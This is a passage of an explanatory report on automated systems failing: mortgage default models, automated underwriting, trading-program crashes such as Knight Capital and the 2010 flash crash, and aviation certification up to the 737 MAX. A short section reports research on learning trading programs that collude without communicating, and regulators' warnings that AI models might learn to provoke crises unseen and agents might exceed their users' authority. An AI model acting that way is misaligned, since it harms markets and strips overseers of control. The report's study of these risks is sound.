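| 2015 | 2005 | Yes | −74% | −55% |

The fourth row matters most because both of its years came after private securitisation collapsed. Even with perfect knowledge of the economy, the model predicted far too many defaults. Models did much better when conditions stayed similar. One built on purchase loans from 2012 was never off by more than 20% from 2013 to 2016.

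A recorded fact about a borrower may predict default strongly or weakly, depending on what happens after the loan is made. Among purchase loans from 2007, borrowers who put no money down were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who put down at least 40%. Among loans from 2016, the gap was 0.9 points. A small down payment raises the risk of default much more when house prices fall than when they rise.

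The paper also tested a random forest, a more sophisticated machine learning method that combined the votes of 2,000 simple decision rules. It usually did worse than the older method, even with perfect foresight. Training on a mixture of good and bad years made the older method steadier but did little for the random forest. The data included only a handful of facts about each loan, though, and a lender with hundreds might see a different result.

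These results don't refute Rajan and colleagues, since a change in the economy and a change in lenders' habits can each break a model. But they make it harder to blame the failure on the peculiar incentives of the boom years. The errors also harm different people, since whoever owns the loans loses money when a model predicts too few defaults, and applicants who would have repaid are refused loans when it predicts too many.

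### One set of rules for many lenders

A lender that uses its own bad rules mostly harms itself and its customers. In the 1990s, many lenders began to use the same two systems, Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. This made correlated failure possible, in which many decisions go wrong together because they depend on the same system.

*Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) measures how automated underwriting systems affected lending and house prices. At first, Fannie Mae's software only automated its existing manual rules, while Freddie Mac's applied new statistical ones. The paper compares early users of the two systems to separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of automation. Lenders had mostly chosen the system of the company that already bought their loans, so the choice probably had little to do with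 how cautious they were.

Under the old manual rules, a household's debt payments could usually take up no more than 36% of its income. A 1996 report found that Freddie Mac's system accepted as much as 72%, at first only for people with strengths such as good credit or large savings. After adopting it, lenders increased their lending at more than 2.5 times the borrower's income by 17% compared with early users of Fannie Mae's system in the same postal area. The increase was not confined to one income group. Automation alone saved only about two days between application and closing.

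The extra borrowing raised house prices. The authors compared areas by the market share that the first users of Freddie Mac's system had held in 1993, before they adopted it. Where that share was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher, prices were 1.8% higher by 1996 and 3.9% higher by 2000. When they compared only nearby areas, the effects were 0.7% and 1.8%. The authors suspect that the effect grew because buyers who had seen prices rise expected them to keep rising.

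House prices in different counties also moved together more closely where lenders had adopted the same system. The typical effect was small, an increase in correlation of about 0.6 percentage points. But in one example, a different lender in each of two counties, with a tenth of its local market, adopts Freddie Mac's system, and the correlation rises by 16 points.

By contrast, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen found in 2019 that underwriting software had no effect on house prices. In their history of the technology, the link between income and mortgage size weakened gradually across the country in the 1990s. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan attribute the disagreement mainly to their own use of differences between lenders, which a national history can't show. Their local evidence seems stronger on whether prices rose more where adopters were common, but much weaker on the national boom. They calculate that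 the two systems could explain around half of the rise in prices from 1993 to 2005 in the areas they studied, but this assumes that every later adopter had the same effect as the first few.

If the software's looser limits pushed up house prices even locally, the software changed the conditions that its own predictions depended on. Higher prices kept defaults low for a while, because owners in trouble could sell, so a check against recent loans would have made the limits look safe.

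### What supervisors asked for in 2011

American rules had required lenders to revalidate their scoring systems since the 1970s, but gave little detail on who should do it or how. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued much fuller guidance, known as SR 11-7, which remained the standard until regulators replaced it in 2026. Kiefer and Mayock quote its definition of model risk, which covers harm from relying on a model's output when that output is wrong or misused. A sound model could therefore still be a risk if a bank used it on the wrong borrowers or in the wrong conditions.

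The guidance expected a bank to keep an inventory of all its models, including those under development or recently retired. The inventory was supposed to record each model's purpose, any limits on its use, who was responsible for it and when it was last validated. A bank can't notice that a model is being used in conditions it no longer suits if nobody knows who is still using it.

Models had to be validated by people who had not built them and had no stake in whether they passed. These validators were to examine the theory and data behind each model, monitor it while it was in use, and compare its forecasts with actual outcomes. That comparison, called back-testing, is the check most relevant to the mortgage failure. The bank was to review each model at least once a year and decide whether it needed more work. The same principles applied to models bought from outside, even when the seller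 kept the method secret.

The guidance rested on a principle it called "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who can get a model changed. It named three conditions. The critics need incentives to find fault, which usually means independence from the builders and pay that doesn't depend on approval. They need the competence to understand the model. And they need enough standing in the bank for managers to act on what they say, which they lack if the sales department can overrule them.

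Back-testing might have given a useful warning before the crisis. The model that Rajan and colleagues built already predicted too few defaults for loans made in 2001, and anyone comparing forecasts with outcomes could have seen this by 2003 or 2004. But checking a two-year forecast takes two years, and investors had bought the 2006 loans, which turned out worst, long before anyone could count their defaults. Lenders that had sold their loans also had little reason to check.

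The guidance applied to banks, and much of the mortgage business was moving to other lenders. According to Kiefer and Mayock, nonbank lenders made 30% of first mortgages in 2007 and half by 2015. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose software most lenders used, had a separate regulator. SR 11-7 asked each bank to consider how its own models might fail together, for example because they shared data or assumptions. But a bank could carefully validate a shared system, find that it worked on its own borrowers, and still not know how many other lenders relied on it.

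## What happened when trading programs acted faster than people could supervise?

A mortgage lender could wait two years to learn that its default model had failed, whereas the owner of a trading program usually finds out within minutes. Even so, a failing program can ruin its owner in that time. People monitoring the programs have seldom stopped such failures soon enough, so most of the safeguards that exchanges and regulators added afterwards are automatic.

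### Selling because prices fall

In the 1980s many American pension funds wanted to own shares without risking a large loss. Portfolio insurance was a way to limit the loss without paying an insurer. A computer model calculated how much of the fund to keep in shares at each price level, so the fund sold shares as prices fell and bought them as prices rose.

A simple version of the rule sets a floor for the fund's value and keeps three times the amount above that floor in shares. A $100 million fund with an $80 million floor holds $60 million in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall 10%, the shares are worth $54 million and the fund $94 million. The rule now allows only 3 × $14 million, or $42 million, in shares, so the fund has to sell $12 million of them, equal to a fifth of the original $60 million.

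One fund can do this without anyone noticing. But a member of the presidential task force that investigated the crash recalls, in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, that programs like this covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares by October 1987. If they had all followed the rule above, a 10% fall would have called for at least $12 billion of sales, regardless of price. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article from a week before the crash, which warned that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

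The insurers mostly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were cheaper to trade than the shares. Their selling pushed the futures below the price of the shares. Other traders' programs then bought the futures and sold the shares, which spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

Bad trade figures and a tax bill started prices falling on Wednesday 14 October. By Friday the S&P 500 was down over 9% for the week, and the portfolio insurers had not finished the sales their models required. Other investors guessed this and sold first. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones fell 22.6%, nearly twice its largest one-day fall in 1929. Three of the insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares that day and futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion.

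The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the banker Nicholas Brady, blamed "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds for deepening the fall. Investors had adopted portfolio insurance under an "illusion of liquidity", the belief that they could always sell without moving the price much. Each program worked as its designers intended, and the failure came from many of them selling at once.

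The programs probably turned a bad week into a historic one, but they were not the only cause. Share prices crashed that month in almost every large market, including many where few investors used portfolio insurance. Carlson adds that New York's systems reported trades more than an hour late, so investors did not know whether their orders had gone through.

### The first circuit breakers

Brady's task force recommended circuit breakers, a single agency to oversee the connected markets, and consistent rules on borrowing to trade. Evidence from the two days of the crash was mixed on whether halts help. Shortly after one o'clock on the Monday, news broke that the SEC's chairman might discuss a brief halt with the New York exchange. Traders sold faster, reportedly because they feared a closure would leave them unable to sell. On Tuesday the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading index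 futures at 12:15, and share prices in New York began to recover, but they fell again when futures trading resumed.

In October 1988 the exchanges adopted a published rule that would stop trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. Moser (1990), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, said its purpose was to halt trading when activity threatens the market itself. He warned that designers of such a system tend to ignore the costs to users they did not plan for.

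A limit fixed in points also becomes stricter as share prices rise. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but a fall of only about 7% still closed the market early. The exchanges then switched to percentages. The New York Stock Exchange now halts trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20%, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*.

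### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

Fears about Greek government debt unsettled markets from the morning of 6 May 2010. An asset manager, identified in Daly's *The Telltale Trade* as Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect the shares it held against a further fall, so it set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was instructed only to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

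The times below are New York time and come from the joint findings that staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the American futures regulator, published that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains both these findings and the preliminary ones from May.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini falls 5.1% |
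| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the CME's software pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rises 6.4% |
| 3:08 | Most prices are close to where they started |

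The program's selling could drive further selling, because each minute it aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the minute before. If the market traded 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 4,500 in the next, and at 150,000 it would aim to sell 13,500. As prices fell, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The same firm had made a sale of the same total size in one day the previous year, but it had used manual trading and programs that took account of price, and the sale had taken more than five hours.

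The CME defended the seller in a reply reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), saying that the orders were genuine hedging and made up less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. That doesn't rebut the regulators' account, because much of that volume came from traders who would sell again within seconds.

*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compares the supply of contracts with what short-term traders could absorb, using records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. High-frequency traders and market makers, who profit by standing ready to buy and sell, together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts. Other traders had to buy most of the 75,000 contracts, and they came forward only after the price had dropped.

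The relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' holdings was the same during the fall as on ordinary days, but the relationship for market makers changed. An earlier draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, first circulated in 2010, went further. It concluded that the high-frequency traders, a group of sixteen accounts, did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could. Some of the researchers had worked for the CFTC. Outsiders cannot check the analysis because the trading records are confidential.

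During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through until the market reopened with an auction. Five seconds is barely enough time for a person to read the screen, so the pause must have worked mainly by giving other programs time to send buy orders. Individual shares had no equivalent safeguard. Once real buyers withdrew, some sales went through at placeholder prices that market makers never expected anyone to accept, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a cent. The market-wide circuit breakers were not triggered because they required a fall of at least 10%.

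The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the earlier price, a threshold they chose after the event. An investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price did not get her shares back.

### The man with the fake orders

Nearly five years later, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. Sarao had been spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program placed four to six very large sell orders just above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that almost nobody could buy from him. On 6 May 2010 it changed these orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts sold. At their peak, the orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell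 orders in the market.

Sarao admitted contributing to the order imbalance that day. He pleaded guilty to two criminal charges, and a court ordered him to pay over $38 million. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* calls the claim that he caused the crash unsupported. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he also manipulated prices on at least eleven other days when no crash followed. His orders may have made an unstable market worse, but the 75,000 contracts explain far more of the fall.

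In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The judge took into account his help in identifying other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

### Knight Capital

In May 2010, many firms' trading programs worked as designed, but two years later one firm's program did something nobody there wanted.

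Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Knight had changed the router to take part in a new service for small investors, which the New York Stock Exchange launched on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the router's failure that day back nine years.

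Knight had once used a function called Power Peg, which sent out small orders until it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the part that counted the shares, so Power Peg would no longer stop if anyone switched it on. In 2012 they needed a flag, a yes-or-no signal, to activate the new service, and they reused the one that had activated Power Peg. They meant to delete the old code at the same time, but a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers.

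When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server with the flag set to yes. In about 45 minutes the router made over 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

| When | The error | What should have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
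| 2003 | Knight left the retired code on live servers | Removing the code, or blocking its use |
| 2005 | Programmers moved the share counter and did not retest | A written rule requiring a retest |
| 2012 | Programmers reused the old flag | A new flag, which the old code would have ignored |
| Late July 2012 | A technician missed one server | A second technician to check the copy |
| 1 August, from 8:01 | The system sent staff 97 emails reading "Power Peg disabled", which nobody acted on | Treating such messages as alerts that someone must answer |
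| From 9:30 | The router kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled | Comparing orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| From 9:30 | The account holding the unwanted shares passed its $2 million limit | An automatic stop at the limit |
| During the 45 minutes | Engineers removed the new code from the seven good servers, which started Power Peg on those too | A plan for when to disconnect from the market |

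Apart from the new flag, these remedies follow the SEC's own criticisms. Most are cheap, and the SEC thought that double-checking the servers could have prevented the episode. The limit is the most instructive remedy, because Knight had set a sensible one but relied on people to notice when the account passed it. Their monitoring screen showed positions but not limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

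Knight was already subject to a rule that required controls against such errors, and its compliance staff had concluded that it met the rule. They had checked that the existing controls worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router itself went wrong. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one trading desk mistakenly quoted prices based on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without looking for the same weakness in others. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the required annual certificate without noticing that it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

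The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The loss had already forced Knight to seek emergency funding from other firms, and the company merged with a rival in July 2013.

### Limits that work without anyone watching

Knight broke the market access rule of November 2010, which makes a broker responsible for every order that reaches an exchange under its name, including orders from customers who run their own programs. The broker must have automatic checks that block duplicate orders, orders of the wrong size or price, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a set credit or capital limit. It must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

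Other safeguards apply at the exchange. Two weeks after the 2010 crash, the chairman of the SEC told Congress of plans to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. Price bands replaced those pauses from 2013. For the largest companies, the band is normally 5% either side of the average price over the last five minutes, and trades outside it cannot go through. If the price stays stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes. Rules adopted in 2014 also require exchanges to test their systems, keep backups and report breakdowns. These rules do not cover brokers like Knight, and in 2025 the SEC dropped a proposal to extend them.

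The European Union went furthest in regulating the programs. Since January 2018 its trading firms have had to test an algorithm before using it, and again after any substantial change. They need a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem. A strategy must also shut off after a set number of repetitions until someone re-enables it, which would have stopped Power Peg. Firms must assess and validate their systems once a year, as banks do with their credit models.

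### Four tests

On 24 August 2015 a wave of selling that began in China reached New York as the market opened. The price bands caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Many were in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other, but they couldn't do this safely while some of the shares were not trading. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell more than 20%, though the index was down only about 5%. The bands prevented one-cent trades, but so many separate pauses made prices harder to work out.

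China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on Monday 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in its main index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. Both limits were reached that afternoon. On Thursday the market hit the first limit within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before the second limit could trap them, and the market reached that limit and closed in about a minute. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

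Fear of a halt had worked the same way in 1987. In China, the gap between the two limits was two percentage points, so an investor returning from the first halt knew that trading might stop again at any moment. The American gap is six points, which seems to have helped in March 2020. As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 hit the 7% limit on four days, stopping trading for 15 minutes each time, but it never reached 13%. The index still closed 12% lower on 16 March, but there was nothing like the disorder of 2010. Chinese markets also had far more small investors, so the spacing of the limits may not explain the whole difference.

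On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that began selling it in pieces over the day. The trader cancelled the order after the program had sold $1.4 billion, enough to make several European share indices drop sharply for a few minutes.

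Citigroup's system showed the trader 711 warnings in a single list that displayed only the first 18 lines, and it let the trader dismiss them all. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, partly because it had no hard block to reject the whole order. Automatic limits still prevented most of the damage. They stopped more than half of the order from leaving the firm, and selling in slices gave a person time to act, which the router at Knight had not done.

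### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

Citigroup had to accept the prices it had sold at. A Singapore case concerned whether a firm could undo trades that two programs had made at an absurd price.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the buy and sell orders there. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and failed to update the program, which could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing orders. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that copied prices from other orders on Quoine's exchange. Its programmer had set it to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market price, whenever there were too few orders to copy.

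Quoine's platform then calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough security for their loans, and automatically bought ether to close their positions. The only seller was B2C2's program. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin, then worth nearly $4 million, for about 309 ether worth roughly $15,000. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms stated that a completed order was irreversible, and its main defence was mistake. Under the common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. Neither program could know anything, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. At trial in 2019 and on appeal in 2020, they looked to the programmer who wrote B2C2's software. The software was deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so his state of mind when he wrote it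 was the best evidence of what B2C2 knew. He had set the fallback price to protect the firm, and the court did not find that he had planned to exploit someone else's error. B2C2 won damages, but the judges did not order Quoine to return the bitcoin, which had risen enormously in value.

Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and any such trader would have known at once that something had gone wrong. His test suits the facts better than the majority's, which depends on what the programmer knew. A programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet, so a firm could benefit from every accident it didn't foresee. The majority's test offers more certainty, which matters on an exchange where each side may already have traded again. Neither test is easy to apply to a program that has learned its own strategy. The trial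 judge confined his reasoning to deterministic programs and left other kinds for later cases.

### Programs that learn to cooperate

The law on market abuse has a similar difficulty. In the United States, spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. Sarao had a program built for the purpose, so his intent was plain. A program that learns by trial and error which orders make money could arrive at the same tactic, and prosecutors would have no one whose intent they could prove. EU regulators are in a better position because they can treat orders that give a misleading signal as manipulation, whatever the trader intended.

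Cartel law has the same gap, since it generally requires some form of agreement. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether trading programs can collude without one. They built simulated markets in which several programs had private information about a share's value and learned to trade on it by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for profitable actions. The programs could not communicate, but they still learned to trade cautiously. This kept prices further from the share's true value and earned the programs more than competing would have.

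In the simulation, the programs came to collude in two ways. In calm markets, they learned that when one traded aggressively the others did too, which cost them all money, so each held back. In noisy markets, each program permanently stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses. The second result is more troubling for regulators because it comes from a shared flaw in how the programs learn, not from strategy. Real markets have many more traders with different methods, so the simulation shows that collusion is possible but not that it is common. Some evidence from outside finance comes from a study of petrol stations in Germany, where some had adopted pricing software. In places with just two stations, profit margins rose if both appeared to use the software but not if only one did.

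In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, without their managers intending it or knowing. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its report for 2026 that AI agents might exceed the authority their users meant to give them and that firms might struggle to trace how the agents reached a decision.

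Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that checking a model once, before use, is inadequate when the model keeps changing. They propose four levels of monitoring software: one beside each model, one covering the whole firm, one that regulators run across many firms, and one that independent auditors run. The regulators' monitor would add the most, because no single firm's records would reveal that its program was cooperating with a rival's. It would also be the hardest to build, since firms guard their trading data. The proposal has not yet been tried in a real market.

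In August 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of ten trading firms' controls under rules inherited from the EU. It found good practice at several firms, but at some, compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people who wrote the algorithms, and the annual self-assessments had gaps.

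## How did aviation learn to trust automatic flight, and why did that fail with the 737 MAX?

Stock exchanges mostly added automatic limits after a market crash had shown the need for them, but aviation regulators ask for more in advance. Before a new airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer has to work out how each automatic system could fail, how often, and what the pilots would do. This method has helped make flying very safe. Regulators also used it to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

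### From the gyroscope to the flight computer

On 18 June 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew a biplane past a crowd on the Seine with both hands in the air while his French mechanic, Emil Cachin, walked out along the wing. ESC's *Celebrating 100 Years of Autopilot*, a US government newsletter, calls this the first public display of an autopilot. Sperry was competing in an aircraft safety contest with 57 entries, and according to HistoryNet only his had a gyroscopic stabiliser. A spinning gyroscope resists being tilted. When the aircraft rolled or pitched, the gyroscope stayed level, and the stabiliser moved the controls until the aircraft lined up with the gyroscope again.

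An autopilot like Sperry's only holds the aircraft steady. If it fails at cruising height, the pilot has time to take over, but near the runway there is no time. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight, using a system with three parallel channels. If one channel disagreed with the other two, the system disconnected it and finished the landing with the remaining two.

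The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, went further. Its computers turn the pilot's stick movements into commands to the wings and tail, within limits that normally prevent a stall or an extreme bank. Airbus used two types of flight computer from different makers, so that one programming error would be unlikely to disable both.

Automation also removed the flight engineer, who looked after an airliner's engines, fuel and electrical supply. By the late 1970s manufacturers were offering aircraft that two pilots could run alone, and the pilots' unions objected. United Airlines had to fly its 737s with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. In March 1981 an agreement with the main American union averted a walkout, and President Reagan appointed a three-person task force to settle the question. The President's Task Force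 on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) reviewed the decision of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to certify the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 for two pilots, and considered the planned Boeing 757 and 767. It concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reported. Two pilots became the norm on new airliners, which left one fewer person to work out what was wrong when several alarms sounded at once.

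### How a regulator approves a design

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft's design. For automatic systems, most of the work lies in the safety assessment, which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains in detail. Simplified, the manufacturer goes through these steps:

1. It lists what each system does and imagines each function failing, including by acting when it should not. Each of these possibilities is a *failure condition*.
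2. It rates how bad each failure condition would be for the aircraft, the passengers and the crew.
3. It looks up how often the guidance allows a failure of that severity.
4. It calculates from the reliability of the parts how often the failure would happen.
5. If the calculation relies on pilots to notice and correct a failure, it checks that they could do so in time.
6. It redesigns whatever does not pass, and documents the rest for the regulator.

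The table gives the allowed rates. The last column shows what each would mean for a fleet that flies 15 million hours a year, or roughly 4,500 airliners each flying nine hours a day.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | One such condition in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 times a year |
| Major | Much more work, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | 150 times a year |
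| Hazardous | Crew may not cope; a few people may die | 1 in 10 million | Three times in two years |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Once in 67 years |

Engineers reach a rate of one in a billion by combining parts. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and a disaster requires two of them to fail during the same one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the chance is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, such as a mechanic who calibrates both wrongly, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes. It also requires that no single failure, however rare, can lead to a catastrophe.

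### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure in the 1960s and 1970s, starting with Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents from all causes at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a target of one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check it against that total was impractical, so they assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target, or one per billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

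For the fleet in the table, the original assumptions imply 15 severe accidents a year. If a design had 100 possible failure conditions, each at the limit of 0.015 accidents a year, system failures would destroy three aircraft every two years. Airlines do much better than that. In 2019 an international review put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The FAA says that its numbers are not accident-rate goals, and credits the good record to designs that survive failures as well as to the calculations.

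The figure of 100 conditions was assumed for convenience. If a more complex aircraft has 300, the allowed total triples without anyone changing the rule. Experience also can't confirm the figure in time to be useful, since a fleet of this size would take 67 years to fly a billion hours.

A bigger weakness is that the safety requirements depend on the severity rating. If a manufacturer rates a catastrophic failure as major, the rules allow it to happen 10,000 times as often. The rule against single failures also stops applying, because it covers only catastrophic failures.

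### The pilot, the investigator and the confidential report

Aviation regulators certify the machine and also set rules for the people who use it. The oldest of these rules holds a pilot responsible even when an autopilot is flying.

On 18 July 1947 an American army fighter hit a small Aeronca Cub over Wauseon, Ohio, killing its owner, Walter Hyde, and his 18-year-old passenger, Joanne Kyle. The fighter was flying at 220 miles an hour under what the court called "robot control". Its pilot testified that he had looked all around every 15 seconds. The fighter covered nearly a mile in that time. He never saw the Cub, and learned of the collision only after returning to base. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a federal judge in Ohio called the duty to keep a constant lookout under robot control "unavoidable". The government had to pay just under $20,000 for the two deaths and the plane.

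The judge didn't have to ask whether the autopilot had worked properly, because it wasn't designed to avoid other aircraft. *Brouse* therefore gives a clear rule for automation whose limits the pilot knows, but it is much less useful when the automation does something the pilot has never heard of.

After an accident, the regulator that approved the aircraft has a reason to favor explanations that don't fault its approval. Since 1975, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, has therefore been independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. Lawyers may not use its conclusions as evidence in damages suits, so an airline risks less by cooperating.

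Confidential reporting grew out of a crash that a warning could have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The following April, the Secretary's Task Force on the FAA Safety Mission (1975) considered no-fault reporting of near accidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began running the scheme instead. NASA removes the names from reports, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

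### One sensor and four seconds

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to Airbus's more economical A320neo and decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. American rules let a manufacturer changing an approved design reassess only the changed parts and the parts they affect. The FAA later commissioned a review from its own experts, NASA and nine foreign regulators. That review, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had followed this rule. The rule was adequate for assessing changes separately, but not for assessing their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew.

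The new engines' size and position changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the plane feel like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS used a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and pushed the nose down without any action by the pilots.

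Boeing first designed MCAS for rare, tight turns at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test flights then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the programme's two most senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser by about 2.5 degrees at low speed.

The redesign made the pilots' reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so with the original limit of 0.6 degrees it stopped after a little over two seconds. A pilot who took ten seconds to react had no more to correct than one who took three. With the new limit of 2.5 degrees, it could run for about nine seconds. A pilot who reacted after four seconds would have to correct 1.1 degrees, and one who took ten would have to correct the full 2.5.

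Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. FAA guidance had long used a similar figure of three seconds, which JATR traced to a 1968 document about autopilots that crews watched constantly. The review could not determine what evidence supported the guidance. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the failure. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA, and the House Transportation Committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found no evidence that anyone did.

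Boeing expected pilots to cope with an unwanted activation in normal flight, so it rated this as a major failure, two steps below catastrophic. At unusual speeds or in unusual manoeuvres, it rated the failure as hazardous, which carried a stricter limit. Boeing met that limit partly by factoring in a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions. With that allowance, a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would pass a limit of once in 10 million hours. JATR objected that this was not standard practice.

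MCAS could therefore rely on one sensor at a time, although every 737 MAX carried two. An earlier version for a military tanker had used both. Under the FAA guidance then in force, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), engineers were to assume that any single part might fail, however unlikely, and to ensure that the failure would not significantly reduce the crew's ability to cope. JATR concluded that MCAS lacked protections such as comparing sensors, and that relying on pilots before trying to design out the hazard went against Boeing's own instructions. Boeing also did not consistently update the hazard documents after the redesign.

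### What the FAA and the pilots did not know

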